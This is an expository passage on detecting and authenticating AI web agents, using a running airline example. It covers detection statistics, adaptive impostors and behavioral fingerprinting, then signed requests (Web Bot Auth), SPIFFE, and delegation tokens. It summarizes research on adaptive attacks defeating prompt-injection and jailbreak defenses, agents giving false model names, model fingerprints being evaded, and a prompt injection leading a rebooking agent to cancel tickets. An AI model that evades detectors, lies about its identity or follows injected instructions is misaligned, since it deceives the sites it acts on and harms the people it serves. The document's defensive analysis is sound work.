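The 11% limit applies to a decision about a single session. In 2023, researchers debated whether more evidence could overcome such limits in detecting AI-written text. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection will get harder as language models imitate human writing more closely, because the TV between human and AI text will shrink. In their artificial language, larger models came closer to their training text. Estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, showed the same trend.

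Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV matters less when a detector has many samples. A single post might not reveal that a Twitter account is a bot, but the account may have hundreds of posts. They showed that if two distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples from each approaches 1 as the collections grow. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

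Schnell observes that the two results don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as two distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much a remaining difference can reveal with enough evidence.

The seat map example shows how seeing more sessions reduces an airline's errors. Suppose delegates and impostors are equally common, and the airline sees one session and guesses "impostor" if the agent skips the map and "delegate" otherwise. It will be wrong 45% of the time. If it has 100 independent sessions that it knows came from the same sender, it can count the skips instead. A delegate would skip the map about 50 times and an impostor about 60 times, so a cut-off at 55 gives an error of about 16%. With 400 sessions, the expected counts are 200 and 240, and a cut-off at 220 gives an error of about 2%.

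The error falls because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of sessions, while random variation grows only with its square root. For the same reason, if the gap in probabilities is halved, the airline needs about four times as many sessions. Chakraborty and colleagues give a similar rule, with the number of samples growing as 1/TV². The airline needs fewer sessions if an impostor occasionally does something that no delegate ever does. If a tenth of the impostor's sessions contain such an act, the airline has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in 44 sessions.

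These calculations depend on knowing that the sessions belong together. Chakraborty and colleagues could assume that one author wrote all the posts on a Twitter account, but the airline can't assume that one sender is behind every session on Ana's account, because a thief may have broken into it. If 99 sessions are Ana's and one is the thief's, the total count hardly changes. And if Ana books only three flights a year, she would need 33 years to produce 100 booking sessions, while the thief needs only one session.

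The airline could instead try to track the thief across many victims' accounts. To do that, it needs something that stays the same across accounts, such as a browser cookie, a device or an internet address, and a thief can change all of these. A secret key that the agent must use every time would be a more reliable link. But an agent with such a key already has a lasting identity that the airline can check directly.

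One long session cannot replace many sessions as evidence, because the hundreds of clicks it may contain all follow from one instruction and are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues found that dependent samples add evidence more slowly. The data processing inequality sets a firmer limit when delegates and impostors share a model and harness. Even with all the clicks in a session taken together, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' behavior cannot exceed the TV between their instructions and circumstances.

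The favorable results also assume that the detector knows both distributions, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes. The airline could learn a good deal about delegates from its ordinary traffic. It knows much less about impostors, because it finds out only about those whose victims complain, sometimes weeks after the flight.

### One impostor in a thousand

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it flags a session. Suppose the airline receives 100,000 agent sessions, 100 from impostors and 99,900 from delegates. If its detector catches 95% of the impostors and wrongly flags 1% of the delegates, it will flag 95 impostors and 999 delegates. Only about 9% of those 1,094 flags will be correct.

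Catching every impostor would barely change that share. Reducing false positives makes a large difference:

| False positive rate | Impostors flagged | Delegates flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

A detector this good would need a TV of at least 0.94, even for the first row. With a TV of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the airline would catch at most 11 of the 100 impostors, and about 1% of its flags would be right.

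People often overlook how rare the thing they are looking for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to computer break-ins, imagining a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the others, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expected that at higher false alarm rates, the person in charge of security would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

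The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, and the rate would be higher on a website under heavy attack. If half of the sessions came from impostors, flags from the detector in the first row would be right about 99% of the time. To judge how far to trust a flag, an airline therefore needs both the vendor's accuracy figures and an estimate of how common impostors are on its own site, which may change from week to week.

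An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors of AI writing wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays written by non-native English speakers. Those detectors are now old, but the airline could make a similar mistake. A detector might wrongly flag 1% of delegates overall while turning away most customers who use an uncommon harness.

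### Goals that require unusual acts

Some harmful goals require an agent to do things that no customer's agent would do. Someone with 10,000 stolen passwords has to try them to learn which still work, and no ordinary errand involves 10,000 logins. Here, the agents behave differently because their instructions differ, even if they run the same model. If the airline can see all the attempts together, TV is close to 1 and a simple count of failed logins may be enough to detect the attack.

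Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a case of this kind from the technology company Cisco. A French-speaking hacker used an AI tool to build a system that exploited a publicly known software flaw. It scanned 9,180 computers on the internet, then collected passwords and source code from 54 systems. Searching that many computers for one weakness requires contacting a great many of them, and defenders can look for contact on that scale.

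Defenders can also set up situations in which an agent with a harmful goal would reveal it. The article passes on advice to plant honeypots, a practical version of Schnell's well-chosen question. These are decoys such as a fake server or a file of fake passwords. An agent sent to buy a flight has no reason to open a password file, so doing so is strong evidence about its goal or about somebody's attempt to redirect it.

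Counting works less well when the attacker spreads out the login attempts. If each of the 10,000 attempts comes from a different address and targets a different account, each one looks like a customer mistyping a password. The airline then has to link the attempts before it can count them. It might still notice an unusual number of failed logins across the site, but it wouldn't know from that which attempts to block.

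A fraudulent purchase may not involve any unusual behavior. A thief's agent buying one ticket searches for a flight, picks a fare, enters a passenger's name and pays, just as Ana's agent does. A passenger name that is new to the account is weak evidence of fraud, since it could be Ana's nephew. Behavior is therefore most useful for detecting harm that depends on high volume or on visiting parts of the site that customers don't use, and least useful for detecting a single theft that follows the same steps as a legitimate purchase.

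Unusual acts can also be authorized. Companies hire security testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do, a practice known as red teaming. According to Martin, the NCSC found attackers using software "originally designed for red teaming". A hired tester and a criminal can use the same program to scan the same server in the same way, and the traffic doesn't show whether the server's owner agreed to the scan.

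AI companies face this problem in the requests they receive. A security researcher testing a repair may ask a model to write code that exploits a known flaw, and an attacker may send the same request, word for word. Because refusing both would hinder people who repair software and helping both would aid the attacker, some AI companies check the identity of security researchers before giving them fuller access to a model's hacking abilities. The check gives the company information that the request doesn't contain, but it doesn't guarantee what a researcher will do with the access. An attacker who can't pass the check may also try to steal or buy an account that has passed it.

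## What happens when the impostor adapts?

The 60% rate at which impostors skipped the map in the seat map example was an assumption. A real thief can change how an agent behaves, and has a reason to do so as soon as the airline starts refusing bookings. Most of the scores for web agents measure how well a detector recognizes agents that nobody had set up to avoid detection.

### Fixed tests and live opponents

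Suppose a detector catches 95% of the impostors in a fixed test set, where the sessions don't change in response to the detector. A thief whose first booking fails can change something and try again, then keep repeating the version that gets through. The detector's true positive rate against this thief's later sessions drops to about zero, even though the detector hasn't changed.

Let A be the set of all ways to run an agent that still get the thief a ticket, and let TPR(a) be the chance that the detector flags a session run in way a. A fixed test reports the average of TPR(a) over whichever ways the researchers happened to record. Security depends on the worst case:

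security = min TPR(a), over all a in A

In practice, a detector is best judged by the lowest detection rate an impostor can force with the time, money and information available. An adaptive evaluation tries to estimate that rate by letting the impostor study the detector and change the attack in response. A fixed test can show that a detector is weak, but a high score doesn't show that it is secure.

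### One round of change and retraining

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran one round of such a contest with the roles reversed, in which the website is the attacker and the agent's user wants to keep the model's identity private. They gave four downloadable models a shopping task in the Browser Use harness, and a classifier identified the models with a macro-F1 of 0.917. When they changed the instructions for all four models, the same classifier's score fell to 0.443, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Retraining the classifier on sessions with the changed instructions raised its score to 0.955.

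| Sessions used for training | Score on original instructions | Score on changed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Changed instructions | Not reported | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The retrained classifier's score is slightly above the original score, so the models still behaved differently under the common instructions, but in ways the original classifier had not learned to detect. The mixed classifier is probably the most useful for a website, since its operator rarely knows what instructions a visitor received. It handles both kinds of session, though it scores a few points lower on each than a classifier trained only on that kind.

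Random delays between actions produced the same pattern. Macro-F1 fell sharply as the delays grew, and retraining on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss on all four sets of tasks. The retrained classifier relied less on timing and more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links.

The website does better in this experiment partly because the agents, unlike a real impostor, had no chance to change again after the retraining.

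### Labels for the new behavior

A defender needs correctly labeled recordings of the new behavior to retrain the classifier. Lugoloobi and colleagues had labeled recordings because they ran the agents themselves. Collecting the sessions for their main experiments took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for models accessed through paid services. A defender could spend less, since under a third of the training sessions brought the classifier close to its best score.

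An airline can do the same with any agent on the market by running the new version on its own site, recording the sessions and retraining. It can't do this with a thief's private setup, and by the time victims complain, the thief may have changed it again.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) tested whether retraining a detector helps it catch a model missing from its training data. The study concerns resellers who charge for one AI model and switch to a cheaper one partway through a conversation. Its detector, a text classifier, was set to flag about 5% of the genuine model's replies. When a DeepSeek model replaced Claude Sonnet, the classifier caught 72% of its replies after the switch, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. Retraining on conversations that contained a switch raised the 72% to 83%. For a MiniMax model missing from the training data, the figure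 was 55% both before and after retraining. An airline would likewise have no examples of a thief's homemade agent to train on.

Decoys can make good examples easier to get. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that require an attacking agent to write a short text, such as a record of a software change, before releasing what look like valuable passwords. A program compares the wording with a stored profile of each known model. A defender can add a model by adding a profile, but this still requires samples from that model. Combining the wording with the names that some agents gave on request identified the right model about 90% of the time among 15 candidates. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable but the writing still helped. The airline's booking page can't use this method because it can't demand such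 a text from customers' agents.

### A perfect score and its boundary

In their July 2026 study, Choudhary and colleagues tested their three-class detector on 2,299 agent sessions at five levels of disguise, from none to elaborate imitation of human movement. It caught every agent at every level. The result did not depend on one measurement, since 1,168 of the 6,188 possible sets of five features were enough to catch all the agents at all five levels.

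All of those sessions used Playwright, and the study doesn't cover agents that deliver their input by other means. The detector was again recognizing traces of Playwright, so the many features that work largely depend on the agent using that one tool. They protect the airline against an impostor who hides one of these traces, but an impostor who doesn't use Playwright might show none of them.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura et al., November 2026) reported that released detectors classified a purpose-built agent's behavior as human. It also reported that newly trained classifiers could distinguish the agent from humans, but less well than they had distinguished earlier imitators.

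The two findings are compatible. Many popular agents, including Browser Use and Skyvern, work through Playwright or something very close to it, so a detector for Playwright's traces will find a large share of the agents on the web today. Most of those agents have no reason to hide. The perfect score is therefore better evidence that the detector can identify ordinary customers' agents than that it can catch an opponent willing to build something new.

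### Naming the model behind a false name

Some tests look for behavior that an agent can't easily change by giving itself another name. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) instructed five downloadable models to claim to be OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the test, an agent must copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool call. Some models garble the string, and when the tool returns an error, they try again. Models differ in how they fail and in the order in which they try repairs. The larger of two Llama models tended to fix the formatting, while the smaller one often cut the string short and failed again.

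With 50 such strings, the method correctly identified the model 96.0% of the time among the five impersonators and the real GPT-4o. Accuracy was 92.8% with ten strings and 65.2% with one. A classifier based on writing style was right only 29.6% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, so the false claims did work against a more obvious test.

Zhao and colleagues tested only six older models, all of which they had profiled beforehand, and they used the same software to connect each model to its tools. They acknowledge that different software could weaken the signal. Their method also requires the agent to carry out the tester's instructions. To use it on Ana's agent, the airline would need the agent to obey instructions from a website, which a well-built agent should be reluctant to do.

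Even a perfect version of the test would not show whether Ana or a thief had sent the agent. An agent caught using a false model name might well be working for Ana. Suppose she pays a reseller for GPT-4o and the reseller quietly supplies a cheaper model. The model's name is false, but Ana did ask for the flight and authorized the agent to book it. Refusing the booking because the test exposed the reseller's dishonesty would penalize Ana, whom the reseller had cheated.

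Behavioral detection has gaps beyond the question of permission. In their study of coding agents, Wang and colleagues point out that evidence about a model's family doesn't establish its version or which company's servers are running it. They also cite work in which a provider tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, so a match may be the result of deliberate imitation.

### Published defenses that failed a second test

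Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how learned systems fail when someone chooses inputs to defeat them, have met this problem repeatedly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses for classifiers and got past all of them. The designers of those defenses had tried to test against adaptive attacks, but their tests were incomplete.

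In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models, testing twelve recent defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model). Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attackers who adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For two of the prompt injection defenses, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95%. In a competition the team held with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario they tried, including ones where the fixed attacks had all failed.

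None of the twelve defenses was a detector of web agents, so the 90% can't be used to estimate how often an impostor would get past an airline. But a defense with a near-zero failure rate on a fixed set could still fail almost completely against an opponent who adapted, and there was no way to tell a strong defense from a weak one using the original numbers.

Adaptive attackers can also defeat fingerprints designed specifically to identify models. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) tested ten recent schemes that let a developer prove that someone else is running its model. The attacks defeated all ten completely while keeping the models useful.

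*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) reports that most safety benchmarks still use attacks that researchers collected before the evaluation began. In the paper's own benchmark of 21 scenarios, the attacker's success rate was 0 to 1% when only the first attempt counted. A website owner who saw only that figure might conclude that the problem was solved.

### What evasion costs

Defenders can reasonably reply that a thief has fewer resources than a research team. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources and, in some tests, full access to the model. An ordinary criminal has less of both. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) shows that the attacker's knowledge can also matter a lot. Opponents who knew every detail of a fingerprint could evade it completely, but nearly all the models remained detectable when opponents knew only the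 general idea.

An airline can therefore gain some protection by keeping its detector's details private, but it would be unwise to depend on secrecy. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and replacing them takes work.

Evasion also costs money, and a defense can succeed by making theft unprofitable. Suppose a thief spends 6,000 euros developing an agent that gets past the airline's detector, and each stolen ticket brings in 300 euros. The thief must steal 20 tickets to break even. If the airline notices the pattern and retrains after ten, the thief has lost 3,000 euros. Speed matters more than accuracy in this example because the airline wins by retraining before the thief breaks even.

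The calculation looks worse for the airline if the thief sells the tool. A hundred buyers would each need to cover only 60 euros, and they could also use the tool on other websites. Stolen tickets also take time to discover, so the airline may still not know about the theft after ten bookings.

Another part of the reply is that a thief has to match many signals at once, and changing one may make it inconsistent with the others. This argument has force when the airline admits only people, because the thief's agent must then look human in every respect. It loses most of its force once the airline admits agents too, because the thief can then match every signal by subscribing to the same product customers use.

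Defenders can also update their detectors and prepare for opponents who adapt. The best measurements come from a neighboring field, the detection of covert influence accounts on Twitter. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained simulated accounts and detectors against each other in turn, then trained one detector on the resulting accounts, from easiest to hardest. It missed 15% of adaptive accounts, compared with 43% for a detector trained only on archived campaigns. False alarm rates were similar, at 10% and 12%.

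When the researchers trained new accounts specifically to evade the finished detector, it missed between 18% and 23% of them. The advantage was smaller but remained. Preparing for adaptation helped, but a 10% false alarm rate would still be far too high for the airline when impostors are rare.

### When honest agents change

A thief changes an agent's behavior to avoid detection and can check whether the change worked. Authorized agents also change, but for reasons unrelated to the airline, such as a software update, and their owners usually don't notice until a booking fails.

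An agent's behavior may sometimes change without even its maker knowing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one measure of GPT-4o's behavior averaged about 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero over eight identical runs in June, under the same version name. The researchers regard a silent update as the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, and the measure is unrelated to browsing, but a version name evidently doesn't guarantee constant behavior. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that the same model can also behave differently when different companies serve it.

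A genuine model can also fail a test without any update. Tian examined tests that prompt a model for random numbers and compare the answers with a reference from new conversations. The answers shift over a long conversation, so with a threshold based on new conversations, the test wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28% of its long sessions and Google's Gemma-3-27B in all of them. Gemma's most common digit had changed from 3 to 7.

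Tian's remedy is to give the genuine model the same conversation and compare its answers with the suspect reply. With checks on four replies, this reduced wrongly flagged sessions to 5.6% and caught 81% of the sessions with a substitute. The four checks together cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The tester needs the whole conversation, so Ana could use the method to check her reseller, but the airline could not, because it sees only clicks and form entries.

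An update to one popular agent product can cause more false alarms on a website than there are impostor sessions. Suppose that 100 of the airline's 100,000 agent sessions come from impostors and 20,000 come from one legitimate product. If a new version of that product leads the detector to flag half of its sessions, the airline gets 10,000 false alarms, or 100 for every impostor session. The airline can loosen the detector for the few days it takes to retrain it, which makes fraud easier, or keep it strict and turn customers away.

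The costs fall unevenly. The thief pays to adapt when it seems worthwhile and can spread the expense over many victims. The airline continually pays for new recordings, retraining and staff to review flags, and it also loses sales. Ana pays a higher fare if her agent fails to buy the ticket and the price has risen by morning. A large agent company could reduce her risk by letting the airline test new versions of its agent before release. But if Ana runs free software on her own laptop with a harness she has altered, the airline can't test it in advance.

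## What does a signed request prove about an agent?

If Ana's agent runs on its maker's servers, the maker can have it sign its requests with a secret key. The airline can check the signature on the first request, so it may not need to study the agent's clicks to find out which product it is. The main method is Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. A valid signature can identify the company behind an agent much more reliably than a pattern of clicks can. But all of that company's customers share the signature, including any thieves.

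### Names and address lists

Every browser sends websites a line of text, the User-Agent, that names the browser and its operating system. Any program can put any text there, and even honest agents use it in confusing ways. In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) recorded a visit from ChatGPT Agent whose User-Agent described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, while another line of the same request gave the operating system as Linux. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major (2026) explain that an agent running on Chrome's underlying software may keep the browser's usual name so that pages display correctly.

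A website can also check whether a request came from an internet address on the operator's published list. Addresses are harder to fake than names, but many agent companies rent theirs from a cloud platform that has other customers. Meunier and Major point out that little ties such an address to the company renting it. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive, and they may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. A list doesn't help with an agent running on Ana's laptop, because its requests come from her home internet address.

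### How the signature works

Web Bot Auth applies a general method for signing web requests, defined in the IETF standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024).

1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed place on its website.
2. The agent's software writes out the parts of the request that the signature will cover, adds the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, and signs the resulting text with the secret key.
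3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers (lines of information that accompany a request). They contain the signature, the list of what it covers, and the address of the operator's website.
4. The airline fetches the directory, or uses a stored copy, and finds the key with the right identifier. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the expiry time.

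The request that Willison recorded included these items, shortened here:

| Item | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | ChatGPT's website | Where to find the public key |
| Covered parts | Site name, method, path, Signature-Agent | What nobody can change without breaking the signature |
| Created | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | When the agent signed |
| Expires | One hour later | When the signature stops working |
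| Key identifier | otMqcjr1… | Which key in the directory to use |
| Nonce | A long random string | Lets the site recognize a repeated request |
| Signature | 1AxfqHoc… | The result of signing all of the above |

The "method" is the type of request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form, and the "path" is the part of the address that identifies a page within the site.

The airline has to rebuild the signed text exactly, because even a small error would make it reject a genuine signature. The ticket marketplace SeatGeek wrote its own program to check ChatGPT Agent's signatures and lists mistakes to avoid, such as adding a second pair of quotation marks around the Signature-Agent value.

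### Copying, altering and replaying

An impostor can name ChatGPT's website in the Signature-Agent header. But the airline then fetches OpenAI's public key, and the check fails because the impostor doesn't have the matching secret key. Under the draft, a site must not apply any policy to the name until the check succeeds.

The airline also has to remember where it found each key. Suppose a thief publishes a key on their own website and sends the airline a request signed with it, so that the airline stores the key. The thief then signs another request with the same key but names ChatGPT's website as the source. If the airline's software looks up the key by its identifier alone, it will find a match and attribute the request to ChatGPT. OpenAI could not detect this, because the airline never consulted OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the website and the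 key as a pair.

Changing a request invalidates its signature only if the signature covers the part that changed. In Willison's example, the signature covers the path but not the body, where a booking form usually puts the passenger's name, so a request with an altered form entry would still pass the check. An operator can close this gap by also signing a digest, a short value computed from the body. The draft doesn't require a digest, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages. Encryption normally prevents outsiders from changing a request on its way to the airline, but an intermediate server that decrypts the traffic could change it.

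Anyone who copies a signature can replay it until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in Willison's example expired after one hour. If a signature covers only the site's name and the Signature-Agent header, the copier can attach it to a request for any page on that site, with any form entries. It won't work on a different site, so a dishonest fare-comparison website can't reuse the signatures it receives to book flights at the airline.

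A nonce can stop replay sooner. The airline records each nonce and refuses any request that repeats one. If it has several servers, they need a shared record, or a thief could send the copy to a server that hasn't received the original. The draft lets each site decide whether to require nonces.

### What the airline learns

If the check succeeds and the directory is on ChatGPT's website, the airline knows that someone holding one of the keys published there signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, this doesn't establish whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorized. The responsible working group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, explicitly puts end-user authentication out of scope.

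The airline must also know who runs the website that publishes the key. A thief could register a plausible domain name, such as one containing "chatgpt" and "booking", publish a key there and produce valid signatures. These signatures would prove only that the sender controls a key published under that name.

Cloudflare, which checks such signatures for many websites, classes agents like Ana's as "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines these as agents that end users generally direct, with requests signed by the platform on which the agents run. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* labels that product an "intermediary", which end users can control. If Ana and a thief who has her airline password both use the same product, their requests carry equally valid signatures from the same company. The signature reliably identifies the product, which is what a behavioral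 classifier tries to do. It doesn't show that a language model took part, because a scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

A dependable product name is still useful because the airline gets it with the first request, before it has seen enough behavior to identify the agent. The signature also keeps working after a software update changes how the agent types or scrolls. If the operator replaces its keys, the airline can still recognize it, because the protocol identifies the operator by its directory's address, which stays the same.

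Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) acknowledges that servers receive requests through intermediaries that hide the user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a new identifier, the Hashed User ID, lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. With it, the airline could block one abusive account and still serve the agent's other users. But an account identifier doesn't include the limits Ana set, so the airline would need separate evidence of her permission.

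A request can also carry more than one signature. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a browser on another company's servers, and the browser adds its own signature. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

If Ana runs free software on her laptop, no agent company signs her requests. She could publish a key on her own website, and the airline could recognize the same sender on every visit. Her key would reveal more about her than a signature she shares with a company's other customers. But other websites could recognize her too, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used for tracking.

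### Identity inside a company

Companies face a similar problem with their own programs. Suppose the airline runs an agent that rebooks passengers after a cancellation, and this agent sends the reservations database a request to change a ticket. The database needs to verify that the request comes from the rebooking agent and not from another program on the company's network.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving identities to workloads, which are running copies of programs. The airline runs an issuer, usually a program called SPIRE, which checks properties of the running process, such as the machine it runs on and its user account. If these match what the airline has registered, the issuer signs a short-lived identity document and gives it to the process. The document names the workload, for instance as "rebooking" within the airline's systems.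 When the rebooking agent contacts the database, it presents this document, and the database checks the issuer's signature.

The two systems differ in who vouches for the key. With Web Bot Auth, an operator vouches for its own key by publishing it, so the airline can check an agent from a company it has never dealt with. With SPIFFE, the airline's own issuer vouches for the workload, and the other programs have to trust that issuer. SPIFFE's short-lived credentials also mean the rebooking agent doesn't need a permanent password.

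Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE and related work the most mature option for authenticating agents, but note that it authenticates the container in which a program runs and doesn't verify what the program will do next. If a prompt injection in a passenger's message makes the rebooking agent cancel somebody else's ticket, the agent's identity document is still valid. SPIFFE also doesn't handle authorization, so the database needs another way to check which tickets the agent may change.

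### Who signs and who checks

RFC 9421 has been a proposed standard since February 2024, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The working group had planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026. The document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows the group approved its first version of the current draft on 1 September.

Some participants have questioned the purpose of the work. According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), the chairs postponed the detailed proposals to revisit the problem, and acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity or use it as a proxy for the bot's behavior, and thought it was a poor proxy. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026)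 proposes an alternative that doesn't tie requests to a named sender.

Some companies already sign their agents' requests, although the standard isn't finished. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six used browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses.

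Google and Meta have since started signing some requests. On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its signatures, according to its *Changelog*. *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, and advises websites to keep checking addresses and User-Agent names as well. The bot-detection company DataDome found that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported at the end of that month that few requests were signed yet.

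An airline that uses a large network or security provider may not need to write software to check signatures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as checking its signatures automatically. Akamai checks the signature on its own servers, then lets the customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. By October 2025, Shopify and Visa had also implemented the protocol, according to PPC Land. Ana still could not use OpenAI's Cloud browser to buy her flight, because at launch it cannot sign in to websites or complete payments.

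There seems to be no public measurement of what share of agent traffic is signed. The airline should expect many legitimate agents to arrive without a signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature. A thief can avoid the check by not signing, a weakness Wang and colleagues observe in all voluntary identification. An honest operator may also hesitate to sign if its agent will probably be refused as a result. An airline that bans agents, as United has announced it will, can most easily enforce the ban against those that identify themselves.

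## How can a person's permission travel with an agent?

An operator's signature can identify the company whose agent is requesting a seat, but it can't confirm that Ana asked for one. To confirm that, the airline needs a statement it can trace back to Ana. Ordinary apps already carry such statements in tokens, and several groups are adapting those tokens for agents. This method works well for one agent at one service, but it gets harder when agents pass work to other agents, when Ana changes her mind, and when the companies involved don't share a login system.

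### Why the agent's word isn't enough

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for this problem, developed when the requests came from workstations and file servers. The logic covers statements made by parties, which can be people, machines, programs or keys. Its central relation is "speaks for". A speaks for B if we can treat any statement A makes as though B had made it. If only Ana holds a secret key, that key speaks for Ana, and a request signed with it counts as hers.

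Suppose an agent tells the airline that Ana wants a seat. In the logic, this is a quotation:

agent says (Ana says "book the seat")

The airline needs the inner part by itself:

Ana says "book the seat"

No rule leads from the first line to the second, because the agent "could be mistaken or lying", as the paper puts it. The missing premise is a statement from Ana, which brings in what the paper calls a handoff:

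if Ana says (agent speaks for Ana), then agent speaks for Ana

Ana, or something that already speaks for her, such as her key, has to state that the agent speaks for her, because the agent can't give itself that authority.

A complete handoff would be risky, since everything the agent said would be treated as if Ana had said it. Lampson and colleagues mention narrower handoffs that cover only some statements, such as requests to read a particular file. They also define a combined party, "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf, which exists only after A has delegated and B has accepted. The airline can give "agent for Ana" fewer rights than it gives Ana, perhaps letting it book seats but not change her email address.

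### Two names or one

If Ana gives the agent her password, the airline sees only Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, meaning that the agent is indistinguishable from the user within the rights it has received. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting for someone else.

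If both names stay visible, the airline's records show whether Ana or her agent booked the seat, which matters if she later disputes the charge. Ana can also revoke the agent's access without changing her password. NIST warns that shared passwords leave gaps in accountability, particularly in financial transactions, where neither side should be able to deny what it did.

A password also gives the agent all of Ana's rights. This problem is separate from impersonation, which can be limited. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token might expire quickly or work only once. Such a token would limit the damage a bad agent could do, but the airline still couldn't tell the agent from Ana.

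### Three linked tokens

South and colleagues proposed in 2025 to keep the two names separate by using a token for each and a third to connect them. Their proposal builds on OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which a login provider confirms a user's identity to other websites.

| Token | Where it comes from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The login provider issues and signs it | Who Ana is |
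| Agent-ID token | Ana or the agent's vendor registers the agent with the login provider | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | Ana signs it | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where to check whether she has withdrawn it |

The references can be hashes, short values computed from the other tokens. If a thief paired Ana's delegation token with a different agent's ID token, the hash would not match. The airline checks that both ID tokens are genuine, that the delegation token refers to them, and that Ana signed it. The airline must trust the login provider, but it doesn't have to rely on any of the agent's own claims.

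The optional information about the agent can prevent honest mistakes. South and colleagues describe a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole record, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent diagnoses the patient from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the token had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

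Somebody also has to turn Ana's wishes into limits a computer can check. South and colleagues distinguish task limits, such as "book a trip to the wedding", from resource limits, such as which accounts and files the agent may use. They recommend starting with resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting a sentence. A language model could translate Ana's instruction into a formal rule, which she would then review. South and colleagues leave testing of that translation to later work, but it is needed because a mistake that Ana overlooks would become a valid, signed permission.

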